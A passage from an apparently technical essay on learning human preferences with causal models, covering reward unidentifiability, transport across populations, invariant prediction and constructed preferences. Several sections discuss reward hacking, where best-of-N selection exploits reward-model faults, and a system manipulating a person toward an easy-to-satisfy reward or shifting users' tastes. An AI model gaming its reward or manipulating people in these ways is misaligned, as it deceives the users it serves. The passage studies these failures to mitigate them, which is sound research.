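Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the strange ones. It would have to specify every bias exactly, including why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They don't prove this, and it may be false, since the shortest description of someone's behaviour might well refer to the person's values and habits of thought. Even then, the sensible pair would only be about as simple as the strange ones, so choosing the simplest pair still wouldn't single it out.

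### Replies to the objection

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and that these judgements often agree. They infer that people share assumptions that don't come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. A few of these, such as the assumption that β is positive, might be enough for a system to learn the rest from data. A Bayesian system needs such assumptions as a prior over planners as well as rewards, because otherwise the probability of someone's behaviour given a reward is undefined.

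Assuming that people are roughly sensible seems a good way to rule out the perfect minimiser, a person who always does what they least want, whom nobody would take seriously. Ordinary cases are harder because the assumption can fit more than one explanation. Someone who eats sweets every evening may enjoy them or may be failing to stop, and a roughly sensible person could do either. A helpful system would buy more sweets in the first case and hide them in the second.

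Researchers can also build known biases into the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which Owain Evans and colleagues infer people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. This approach depends on having a good list of biases. *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* (Steinhardt, 2018) explains what can happen when a model leaves something out. Suppose people prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include the temperature. The model may attribute the preference to something else that varied with temperature. It may also estimate that people value the drinks more equally than they do, so that noise can account for the unexplained choices. It could still predict purchases well in similar conditions.

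Steinhardt suggests judging a model by its predictions in many different situations, including after interventions, which is close to the argument for SCMs. This test would expose the mistake about drinks but not the perfect minimiser, because that model predicts correctly in every situation.

People can also say what they want and which of their choices they regret. The proof still applies, because speech is behaviour too, and for any values there is some planner that would produce the same statements. In practice, these statements could help a great deal if the system may assume that people usually mean what they say. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values vary with the order of questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

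Evidence about how someone reaches a decision could also help. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls a bet. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the better hand. So the same call could come from opposite values. If Alice were a computer program, we could find out which explanation is right by reading her code, provided that we knew what its variables stood for. Doing this with a human brain is much harder.

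### What comparisons still leave open

Once developers assume a model of how people decide, they can prove what people's choices can reveal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) did this for several kinds of data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, assuming an unlimited amount of each. They consider ambiguity harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same outcome in the intended use.

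One kind of data consists of comparisons between complete courses of action from a starting state, with Bradley–Terry noise of a known strength. These leave open the rewards of steps that nobody could reach. They also can't detect potential shaping, which adds the following amount to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount on future rewards, and Φ can be any function that has the same value in every starting state (and is zero in states where the task ends). Along a complete course of action, the additions cancel out except for −Φ(start), which is the same for every course of action, so comparisons between them don't change. The best policy also stays the same, so the ambiguity is harmless if the system only needs to find that policy.

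If people can also compare fragments of behaviour of any length, only the rewards of impossible steps remain undetermined. Even a constant added to every reward becomes detectable, because it is counted more times in a longer fragment.

People's choices would reveal less about their preferences if they never made mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people pick the better option 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1 and 88% when they differ by 2, so the frequency shows how much better the option is. Someone who never errs would pick it every time in both cases. The data might then show that this person prefers A to B and B to C, but not whether they prefer B to an even chance of A or C.

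Noise in people's choices can help a system learn how strong their preferences are, but Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the noise's exact form. The noise term in a structural causal model can therefore affect the strengths the system learns. If people err in a different way than the model assumes, the system may learn the wrong strengths even from unlimited data.

Learning from behaviour leaves more of the reward undetermined than learning from comparisons does, which matters if the system will use the reward in another environment. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a garden or a car park, and behaviour reveals only that its average reward is 5. The garden might be worth 10 and the car park 0, or the reverse. If the action always leads to the garden in the new environment, its learned reward could be 10, 0 or any other number. Skalse and colleagues prove that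 this can happen for every action whose effects have changed, as long as rewards may depend on where an action leads. Comparisons avoid the problem for outcomes that people can compare directly, but they can't determine the value of outcomes that were impossible in the original environment.

### Deciding and asking

When the data leave a range of possibilities open, the best decision may depend on how someone weighs them. In *Treatment Choice under Ambiguity Induced by Inferential Problems*, Manski (1999) describes this as ambiguity about which choice is optimal.

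When a causal model can only give a range for an approval rate, the developer still has to choose a rule for deciding between answers. Suppose again that 55% of all raters would approve of the plain answer and between 42% and 82% would approve of the formal one. A developer who wants the best worst case will choose the plain answer. One who considers every value in the range equally likely will choose the formal answer, because its expected approval is 62%. A developer who wants to minimize the largest possible regret will also choose the formal answer, because it could be at most 13 points worse than the plain one, while the plain one could be up to 27 points worse than the formal one.

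It may be better to ask raters, by showing the formal answer to a random sample of those who would otherwise have seen the plain one. This would estimate the missing number directly, but it is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. If just 40% of raters would approve of the plain answer, the formal one would be better even at the lowest approval rate in its range, so there would be no need to ask. A system that checks this first would defer to people less often than one that defers whenever its models disagree.

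### Planning over several hypotheses

A system that has to act before it gets an answer can plan for several possibilities at once. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) provides a theory of how to do this with a causal model. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a planning problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state.

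Ceriscioli and Mohan's example is a delivery rover that moves to a place with different friction or visibility. They represent such a shift as an intervention σ on one or more mechanisms. The agent keeps a joint belief b(s, σ) over states and shifts. After each action, it compares what it observes with what it would expect under each combination of state and shift, and updates the belief by Bayes' rule. If the wheels keep slipping, for instance, a shift in friction becomes more probable.

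On whether this extra uncertainty makes planning intractable, Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that unknown shifts of their kind preserve a property that standard planning methods rely on, for any finite number of steps. The property is that the value of the best plan is a piecewise linear and convex function of the probabilities. Suppose a fast route earns 10 on a normal road and loses 10 on a slippery one, while a slow route earns 4 on either. If q is the probability of a slippery road, the fast route is worth 10 − 20q on average, so it is the better choice when q is below 0.3. Plotted against q, each plan's value is a straight line, and the best plan's value follows whichever line is highest. Some other kinds of uncertainty about how the world works destroy this shape.

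The agent can't always identify the shift. If a fair coin now lands heads 75% of the time, the shift might have turned half of all tails into heads, or it might have turned every tail into heads and half of all heads into tails.

The paper doesn't include experiments. It treats the reward as known, so it covers uncertainty about the environment but not about what people want. The reward can depend on hidden variables, so it seems possible to include a person's preferences among them. But the agent would then need a model of how preferences lead to the choices it observes, and Armstrong and Mindermann's objection would apply to that model.

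Planning over several possible rewards also carries a risk if the system can influence people. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that assigns a small probability to a reward that is very easy to satisfy. The system may still increase its expected reward by making the person act according to that unlikely reward.

### Penalising unfamiliar or uncertain rewards

Other methods make a system cautious without a causal model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, studied best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model selects the one with the highest score. As N grows, the selection increasingly favours answers that exploit faults in the reward model. Their remedy lowers the score of unfamiliar answers:

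adjusted score = r(x, y) − λ × (prediction error)

A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. Its predictions are less accurate for unusual answers, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty for unfamiliarity.

The table shows the percentage of questions a small Llama model answered correctly. Each cell gives the best result at any N, then the result at N = 512. Yu and colleagues trained the penalty only on questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. MATH-500 contains harder maths, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning.

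| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder tests, it worked best without the reward model, which means picking the most typical answer was better than picking the one with the highest reward. The penalty helped there mainly because the reward model was so poor. The penalty also depended on the reward model's features. When Yu and colleagues used features from a random network instead, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%.

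In one example, a long, wrong solution ranked first out of 1,000 under the reward model but 996th with the penalty, probably because it didn't follow the required format. A correct answer in an unusual format could presumably be ranked low for the same reason.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses disagreement instead of unfamiliarity. The agent keeps five estimates of each action's value and receives ratings from three simulated annotators. It then picks actions by the following score, where μ is the average estimate, σₘ the disagreement between the estimates and σₕ the disagreement between the annotators:

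J = μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ))

Here α and β weight the two kinds of disagreement. In a 10 × 10 gridworld with traps that give misleading rewards, the agent entered traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, 93.6% less than the roughly 4,290 times for a standard method. But it may have avoided the traps without often reaching the goal, since its average reward per episode was only 1.23 and reaching the goal was worth 10. The absolute numbers are also hard to interpret, because another comparison in the paper, on a grid of the same size, gives 10 visits against 141.

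The formula's penalty can also favour uncertain actions when values are negative. With a denominator of 2, an uncertain action worth −10 scores −5, which beats an action worth −8 with no uncertainty. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score covers only positive values.

Both methods assume that errors in the reward are largest where the system is unsure or the situation is unfamiliar, as Singha states. This assumption fits some of the failures in Tien and colleagues' experiments, such as the robot arm that spun far faster than any in the training data, but not errors that are common in the data. An answer padded to an ordinary length looks familiar, and if all the annotators like long answers, they won't disagree about it. An SCM with a two-headed arrow between length and approval would mark the estimated effect of length as doubtful even there, but only if someone had drawn the arrow.

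## Carrying the model to a new population or environment

The third advantage that Moreno Casares claims for causal models is transport. An ordinary reward model merges who the people in the data were with how each kind of person judges, although the two can change separately. A causal model represents them as separate mechanisms, so a developer can replace the part that has changed and keep the rest, but only if they know which part has changed.

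### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a formal theory of transport for experiments. In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know how well the treatment would work in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, a second trial is unnecessary. The researchers can take the effect at each age from Los Angeles and the share of people of each age from New York:

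P*(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome, and the sum runs over every age z. An asterisk marks the new population.

The formula assumes that people of the same age respond alike, and a selection diagram makes that assumption visible. The analyst starts with the causal diagram that both populations share, then adds a square node, S, with an arrow into each variable whose mechanism or noise might differ between them, using a separate node for each variable. In this example, S points only to age. The missing arrow from S to the outcome represents the assumption. An analyst who knew nothing about New York would have to draw an arrow from an S node into every variable, and then no result from the trial would carry over.

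For more complicated diagrams, Pearl and Bareinboim use the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). An effect is transportable if these rules can separate S from every term that contains a do. Researchers can then estimate the terms with a do from the old experiment and the others by observing the new population. Pearl and Bareinboim also proved that if no such rewriting exists, the effect isn't transportable without further assumptions.

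### A different mix of people

The same formula applies to preferences. Suppose experts and novices approve of detailed and concise answers at the rates in the first two rows of this table. The last two rows are averages for two populations.

| | Detailed answer | Concise answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Novices | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Population with 80% experts | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Population with 20% experts | 0.50 | 0.74 |

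With 80% experts, the approval rate for detailed answers is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. With 20% experts, it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50. The better answer changes from detailed to concise, even though experts and novices judge answers the same way as before. The two kinds of answer are equally popular when half the population are experts.

A developer with data from the first population needs only one new number, the share of experts in the second population, which is much cheaper to collect than new judgements. A reward model fitted to the first population without recording expertise would keep scoring detailed answers higher. If the system can identify experts, it can give each group the answer it prefers, and the average preference matters less.

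Some differences need no correction. If the new service differs only in showing people more detailed answers, S points to the answer, not to expertise or approval. Pearl and Bareinboim prove that an analyst can ignore such an arrow, because the original experiment randomised the answers and so removed the influence of whatever normally determines which answers people see.

### The same data can need different formulas

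The formula can fail if the developer records a stand-in for expertise instead of expertise itself. Pearl and Bareinboim show this with language skills as a stand-in for age, and a similar case is easy to construct for preferences.

Suppose a developer records only whether people write in jargon. In the first population, which is 80% experts, three quarters of the experts use jargon and none of the novices do. So the 60% of people who use jargon are all experts, and the other 40% are half experts and half novices. Jargon users approve of detailed answers at a rate of 0.9, and the others at 0.65.

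In the new population, only 15% of people use jargon. If the developer puts jargon into the formula as z, it predicts approval of 0.69 for detailed answers and 0.63 for concise ones. But there are two possible reasons for the drop in jargon:

- Only 20% of the new population are experts, and their writing habits are the same as before. The true rates are then 0.50 for detailed answers and 0.74 for concise ones.
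- The new population is still 80% experts, but few of them use jargon. The true rates are then 0.80 and 0.56.

The prediction is wrong in both cases, and in the first it favours the wrong kind of answer. To tell which case applies, the developer has to know why the populations differ, not just how many people use jargon. The position of S in the diagram represents why they differ.

The formula also changes if the answer affects z. Suppose people who read a detailed answer to the end approve of it at a rate of 0.9, and those who give up approve at 0.3. Approval is then 0.78 when they read at their desks, where 80% finish, and 0.54 when they read on their phones, where only 40% do. The weights should be the shares of people who do and don't finish a detailed answer, P*(z|x), rather than the shares for answers in general. This calculation would be wrong if something unrecorded, such as interest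 in the topic, affected both finishing and approval.

### People who judge differently

Suppose the new population also consists of 80% experts, but these experts work in a hurry. They approve of detailed answers at a rate of 0.6 and concise ones at 0.9, while novices judge as before. The true approval rates are now 0.56 for detailed answers and 0.88 for concise ones. The mix of people hasn't changed, so the formula still predicts 0.80 and 0.56. Changing the weights can't correct the prediction for concise answers, because the old rates were 0.5 and 0.8, and no weighted average of these can reach 0.88.

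In the selection diagram, S now points to approval. Pearl and Bareinboim consider the simplest case of this kind, in which a treatment affects an outcome and S also points to the outcome. Researchers can then learn the effect from data on the new population alone, and the old experiment doesn't help. For preferences, they would need to collect new judgements, at least from the people whose judgement may have changed.

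Sometimes a developer can explain a difference in judgement as a difference in the mix of people. Suppose hurried experts judge alike everywhere, and some of the experts in the first population were in a hurry. If the developer records time pressure, the arrow points to time pressure instead of approval, and the developer can reweight as before. This is a good reason to record circumstances as well as personal characteristics, but someone has to suspect that a circumstance matters before the data are collected.

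Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that their method needs background knowledge about where two populations may differ, and that supplying it is more demanding than drawing a diagram for one population. Researchers can use transport to work out what this knowledge implies, but not as a substitute for it.

### Looking for links that stay the same

When nobody knows which mechanisms differ, data from several environments may help. Invariant prediction looks for features whose link to the preference is the same in every environment, because a causal mechanism should stay the same when other parts of the world change.

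In the example of the careful and careless writers, suppose the original figures come from one website, where half the writers are careful and readers approve of 82% of long answers and 18% of short ones. On a second website, 80% of writers are careful, length has nothing to do with care, and readers approve of 74% of both long and short answers. The link between length and approval differs between the websites, so length alone fails the test. Care passes because on both websites readers approve of 90% of careful answers and 10% of careless ones.

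Invariant causal prediction, a method from 2016, tests every set of features in this way and keeps only the features shared by all the sets that pass. Here two sets pass, care alone and care with length, so the method correctly picks care.

The method is cautious, and it would have named no cause if half the writers on the second website had been careful too. Overall approval would then have been 50% on both sites, so a model with no features would have passed. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) note in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that this often happens in practice, when the environments are too similar or a hidden factor affects the outcome. A link that was stable in the available environments may also change in the next one. The paper gives an example in which the method finds one true cause but misses another that later shifts,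 so its predictions can become arbitrarily bad.

Testing sets of features is impractical for raw text or images. In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which instead trains a network to find a representation of the input whose link to the outcome is the same in every training environment.

### Attempts to apply this to users

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Feder, Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) applies invariant prediction to recommendation systems. In one example, users choose films for their production quality, but quality happens to correlate with genre in the data. A model that relies on genre will fail when the mix of genres changes.

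Their main idea is that users have causal beliefs of their own, and that these beliefs affect the data. Someone shopping for a vintage coat sees a description and a photo but can't see when the coat was made. The shopper therefore estimates the coat's value by averaging over what it might be:

estimated value = Σ (value if the hidden facts are h) × (believed probability of h in this shop)

Suppose a genuine coat is worth 1 to the shopper and a modern copy is worth −1. In a shop where the shopper thinks 70% of such coats are genuine, the coat's estimated value is 0.4, and the shopper buys it. In a shop where the shopper thinks only 40% are genuine, the estimated value is −0.2, and the shopper doesn't buy it. The coat, the photo and the shopper's values are the same in both shops. A developer who saw only the choices might conclude that people's preferences differ, when only their trust in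 the shop differs.

Feder and colleagues penalise a model if its predictions depend on the environment. The right penalty depends on whether a user's choice is an effect or a cause of the item's features in the user's causal graph, so the developer needs to know which of these two classes each user belongs to. They also prove that two users with different graphs can need different models in a new environment, even if they produce identical data. In their experiments, taking the graphs into account improved predictions in new environments, and a rough guess at a user's class was enough. Getting users' causal beliefs wrong could lead to poor predictions.

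Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, study cases where the outcome causes the features, as when a reader's approval leads to a thank-you message. If all the available features are effects, a model restricted to causes has no features to use. Jiang and Veitch therefore assume that the mechanisms by which the outcome produces the features stay fixed, while some other relationships change. They distinguish two goals. The first is a predictor that works equally well in every environment, though it may be far from the best one for any particular environment. The second is a representation from which a system can learn a good predictor for a new environment with only a few examples. They also note that no predictor can be robust to every kind of shift.

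The second goal seems more suitable for preferences, since different groups really do want different things. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, pursue a related idea without drawing a causal graph. They assume that each user's reward is the sum of a personal part and a part that everyone shares:

r(s, a, user) = r_personal(s, a, user) + r_shared(s, a)

The shared part is a large penalty for unsafe actions. The aim is to transfer this penalty to a new task whose own reward does not depend on safety.

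The obvious method is to train one reward model on everyone's choices and add it to the new task's reward. Lin and Brown prove that, given unlimited data and a large enough penalty, this model ranks safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour. But it also learns users' personal goals, and if one type of user supplies enough of the data, it copies that type's entire ranking.

Their own method infers each user's type from their comparisons and learns a behaviour that suits each type. For a new task, the system is trained only on the task's reward, but it can act only by switching between these learned behaviours. Since all of the behaviours avoid what every user dislikes, switching between them should be safe too.

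The table shows averages over six simulated control environments. Reward is relative to a method that knows the true safety penalty, and safety cost is relative to a method that ignores safety.

| Method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore safety | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Add one shared reward model (equal weights) | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Switch between learned behaviours (two versions) | 0.92–0.93 | 0.02–0.03 |

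When one type of user supplied ten times as much data as the others, the reward and cost of Lin and Brown's method changed by less than 0.02, while the simpler method's performance fell by at least 0.1. In a small language test with one question and three kinds of answer, their method reduced the safety cost from 0.24 to 0, but the task reward fell from 0.95 to 0.75.

A program generated all the preferences from the assumed formula. When Lin and Brown flipped some of the choices at random, the system became less safe. In terms of selection diagrams, the method assumes that S doesn't point to the shared part of the reward. If a new population had a different idea of what is safe, the method would carry over the old one.

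### Evidence against causal features

The strongest empirical challenge comes from *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024), which used 16 tasks on data in tables, such as predicting income, diabetes or whether a hospital patient will die. Each dataset covers several groups or places, so Nastl and Hardt could train models on some and test them on others.

For each task, they used existing research to sort the features. For diabetes, they classified education, former smoking, sex and marital status as causal. A wider "arguably causal" set also included features such as obesity and diet, which affect the risk of diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis. They classified high blood pressure and heart disease as effects. They then trained many kinds of model on each set of features, training about 42,000 models in the main experiments.

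Models that used all the features had the highest accuracy on all 16 tasks, up to the margin of error, in both the original and the new groups. The wider causal set also did better than the narrow one. Using only causal features reduced the drop in accuracy between original and new groups on just one task, hospital mortality, where the model avoided a drop by predicting the more common outcome almost every time. In the five tasks that had features classified as effects, adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new groups.

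Some of the narrow causal sets contained very few of the available features. The set for hospital mortality had only 5 of 7,491, and in seven tasks the models trained on causal features mostly predicted the majority outcome. The comparison is therefore rather harsh on the narrow sets, but this doesn't explain why the wider sets did no better than all the features. Errors in sorting the features are also unlikely to explain the result. Nastl and Hardt tried 500 random sets of features per task, and hardly any did significantly better than the full set. The few exceptions were in a task about whether students answer a question correctly, where removing the skill being tested helped, even though it is almost certainly a cause.

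On the eight tasks with enough data to test them, IRM and four related methods that search for invariant links never improved on ordinary models trained on the wider causal set. Invariant causal prediction, which also searches for such links, found causes in only one of six tasks.

Earlier work on IRM had also been discouraging. Nastl and Hardt cite Rosenfeld and colleagues, who identified major cases in which IRM fails, and *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which compared many methods on images. No method designed for new environments, including IRM, was consistently better than ordinary training on the pooled data.

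Nastl and Hardt stress that these results don't contradict the theory. The theory shows that a model based on all the direct causes has the smallest possible worst-case error when the other features may change by any amount and the outcome's own mechanism stays fixed. It doesn't show that such a model is best after an ordinary, moderate change. Real datasets also rarely contain all the causes. Nastl and Hardt conclude that supporters of causal methods need to produce real datasets on which these methods succeed.

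### Replies

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examined three of the datasets on which causal features had done worst. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had classified as causal were among those whose link to the outcome changed most between groups, while many non-causal features had a stable link. In the income data, for instance, the link changed a lot for place of birth and race. Machlanski and colleagues suggest that either the classification was wrong or hidden factors affected both the features and the outcome. They therefore think Nastl and Hardt's study shows that the assumptions behind causal prediction didn't hold in these datasets, but doesn't test how well causal prediction works when they do.

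They also ran a small simulation in which the links between the non-causal features and the outcome either stayed the same or reversed completely. The model with all the features did better when the links stayed the same, and the causal model did better when they reversed. This matches the theory, but a complete reversal is an extreme shift. The simulation also uses the supposedly non-causal features to generate the outcome, so it actually compares stable and unstable links.

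The reply is a reasonable defence of the theory but a weaker one of the practice. If researchers with access to the medical and social literature can't find the stable features in well-studied data about income or diabetes, developers will probably struggle at least as much with preferences, where the features are less clear and hidden factors are common.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) provides some evidence that a causally motivated method can improve worst-case accuracy. The method it introduces was about as accurate as other methods on average across environments, but it was the most accurate when each method was judged on its worst environment. Accuracy in the worst environment may matter more than average accuracy when a failure in one group would do serious harm.

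### Why extra features usually help

The earlier length example shows why using all the features so often works better. In that example, people value an answer at 2C, where C is the quality of its content. The model that included length had weights of 0.78 on a noisy measure of content and 0.73 on length, while the model without length had a weight of 1 on the content measure.

Now suppose both models move to a new setting where the correlation between content and length is r, and everything else stays the same. The first model's average squared error is:

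(2 − 0.78)² + 0.78² + 0.73² − 2 × (2 − 0.78) × 0.73 × r ≈ 2.63 − 1.78r

The second model's error is 2.00 whatever the correlation, because it doesn't use length.

| Correlation in the new setting | Error with length | Error without length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.03 | 2.00 |
| 0.6 (as in training) | 1.56 | 2.00 |
| 0.35 | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 2.63 | 2.00 |
| −0.6 | 3.70 | 2.00 |

Dropping length improves accuracy only if the correlation falls below about 0.35. A fall from 0.6 to 0.4 would make the model with length less accurate and leave the other unchanged, but the model with length would still be the more accurate of the two. If most of the shifts in Nastl and Hardt's datasets were this moderate, that would explain much of what they found. The example also shows why their result doesn't establish what happens after a large shift.

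Kostin and colleagues give a similar example with two causes and two effects of an outcome, such as the causes and symptoms of an illness. In the new population, both causes and one effect shift by t, while the other effect keeps its link to the outcome. The noise in each variable has variance 1.

| Features used | Average squared error in the new population |
|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable effect | 1/2 |
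| All four features | 1/3 + t²/9 |

Using all four features works best when t is below about 1.22. Above that, dropping only the unstable effect works best. Using only the causes is never the best option here, and it beats using all four features only when t exceeds about 2.45. Restricting a model to causes therefore discards useful information if some effects are stable, as Machlanski and colleagues also argue.

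Nobody knows t in advance, but a few labelled examples from the new population can help choose between models. Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the models' errors. With fewer examples, no method can choose reliably. Large shifts make Δ large, so a few examples are enough to reject a model that has become unreliable. When Δ is small, choosing the wrong model increases the error only slightly.

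Simulations of the example tested this with 4 and 8 labelled examples. Causal knowledge helped by reducing the number of models to choose from, mainly after medium shifts, where 4 examples were too few to rule out bad models. After large shifts, the method did equally well without causal knowledge, starting from every possible set of features. A small sample from the new population can therefore partly replace a causal model. But the theory covers linear models, and a reward model for language has far more than four possible features.

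### How large a shift, and in which mechanism?

Before moving a preference model to a new setting, a developer has to estimate how large the shift is and which mechanism it affects. The mechanism matters because the relative performance of two models can vary considerably with the kind of shift.

In the length example, suppose the correlation stays at 0.6 but the content measure becomes less reliable, perhaps because the new topics are harder to assess. If the measure's noise has variance v instead of 1, the error is about 0.95 + 0.61v with length and 1 + v without it. The model with length has the lower error for every v, and the gap widens as v grows. A developer who dropped length as a precaution would make the system less robust to this shift.

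Suppose instead that readers start to care about length itself, so that the value of an answer becomes 2C + mL. The error is 1.56 + m² for the model that uses length and 2.00 + 1.2m + m² for the model that omits it. Omitting length is better only if readers come to dislike it enough that m is below about −0.37. If they come to like it, with m = 1, the errors are 2.56 with length and 4.20 without. Neither model has learned the new taste, and reweighting the old data would not reveal it. An AI system may itself cause such a change in taste.

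A developer can check whether judgements have changed by asking people in the new population to judge some of the same answers, then comparing approval rates with the earlier ones separately for experts and novices. If each group judges as it did before, the populations differ only in their mix of experts and novices, and the transport formula applies. Ratings from 50 experts would easily distinguish an approval rate of 0.9 from one of 0.6. Distinguishing 0.9 from 0.85 would take around 300 experts, but a change that small wouldn't alter which answer to give them, because they approve of concise answers at a rate of only 0.5.

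## When the preferences themselves change

Transport relies on people of the same kind continuing to judge in the same way. That assumption is doubtful for human preferences, because people partly work out what they prefer when asked, and an AI system may change what its users want.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of winning $10 and another a 15% chance of winning $60, so each is worth $9 on average. Many people choose the safer bet when offered a pair like this, but many of them put a higher price on the riskier one when they price each bet separately. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic made this effect, called preference reversal, famous in the 1970s. No single reward function fits both answers, because the choice implies a higher reward for the safer bet and the prices imply the opposite.

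*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites Lichtenstein and Slovic among the evidence that people often form a preference on the spot, from framing and context, instead of drawing on a stable internal ranking. It also cites an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read its mortality rate, although both described the same probabilities.

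A developer could add the form of the question to the causal graph as a cause of the recorded choice. This works if people have stable preferences that the question distorts. If they have no preference until someone asks, the reward in the graph doesn't correspond to anything. The developer can't tell from choices alone which is the case, just as choices alone can't separate values from decision procedures.

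Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, avoided this problem by supplying the reward themselves. Participants learned the scoring of a delivery game, in which players lose 1 point per move and gain 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching the destination. They then saw pairs of short routes and picked one from each pair.

People could reasonably judge such pairs by the score so far or by the best possible final score, and the two rules can disagree. Suppose one route has scored −1 so far and ends 8 moves from the destination, while the other has scored −3 and ends 4 moves away. The first route has the better score so far, but if no coins remain, its best possible final score is −1 − 8 + 50 = 41, against −3 − 4 + 50 = 43 for the second. Most reward learning assumes that people compare scores so far.

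The researchers tried to move people towards one rule or the other. The table shows the percentage of choices that fitted each rule, first in a control group and then in the group they tried to influence.

| Intervention | People per group | Score so far | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the relevant score beside each route | 39–43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Teach the rule | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
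| Teach the rule, then switch to a new game | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Change only the question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

All the increases were statistically significant, and the two small decreases were not. In the last row, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices about 10 percentage points towards the score so far. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no clear effect, perhaps because people already tended to judge that way.

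The groups in the last three rows were small, and the significance tests count individual choices, so they probably overstate how certain the results are. The question also changed with the teaching. Participants were asked directly which path had the highest score under the rule, so some may have been doing arithmetic rather than expressing a preference. Those who learned the score-so-far rule rated their agreement with it at only 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for the other rule. Reward models trained on the influenced choices usually led to better play, but teaching the score-so-far rule in the original game made the results worse.

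Everyone in the experiment knew the same scoring rules, so the interventions mainly changed how people turned a reward into a stated preference. In a selection diagram, S would point to the recorded choice, not to the reward. A developer who rewords the question and then compares two populations could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a change in what people value.

### Ends and means

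What people want may change less than their answers do. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values such as security and benevolence. They cite research in which people often kept a goal but changed how they pursued it, and other research in which abstract values were relatively persistent.

A causal graph can represent this difference. Suppose a reader prefers answers that cite sources, partly because those answers are more often correct. The graph has these arrows:

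citations → correctness → reward

citations → reward

The path through correctness represents wanting citations as a means, and the direct arrow represents wanting them for themselves. Let K be 1 if an answer has citations and Q be 1 if it is correct, and let the reward be 10Q + bK. The average advantage of an answer with citations is then:

10 × [P(Q = 1 | do(K = 1)) − P(Q = 1 | do(K = 0))] + b

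With one AI system, 90% of answers with citations are correct, compared with 60% of answers without them, so the advantage of answers with citations is 3 + b. A new system often cites sources that don't exist, and only 50% of its answers with citations are correct, compared with 60% of those without. The advantage is now −1 + b. A reader who wanted citations only as a means (b = 0) should now prefer answers without them. A reader who also likes citations for themselves, with b = 2, should still prefer answers with them, but by 1 point instead of 5.

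The 10 and the b describe what the reader values, and they stay the same after the change. The expression in square brackets describes the world, so a developer can update it by checking answers for correctness, without collecting new judgements. A reward model trained only on whether answers have citations would learn the old total, 3 + b, and still apply it to the new system.

To estimate b, a developer can ask readers to compare two answers they know to be correct, only one of which has citations. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, they will pick the one with citations 50% of the time if b = 0 and 88% of the time if b = 2. The readers need to know that both answers are correct, because people who haven't noticed the invented sources will keep choosing answers with citations in order to get correct ones.

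Whether something counts as an end or a means depends on what the graph includes. Correctness is an end in this graph, but in a larger one it might be a means to making good decisions. Ends can also change. Kanwal and Tran describe differences in values between generations and shifts in priorities as people age. Choosing an option can also lead people to value it more, mainly when their initial preference was weak. It still seems reasonable to expect ends to last longer than means, but a developer would need to check them from time to time.

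### Whose preferences count

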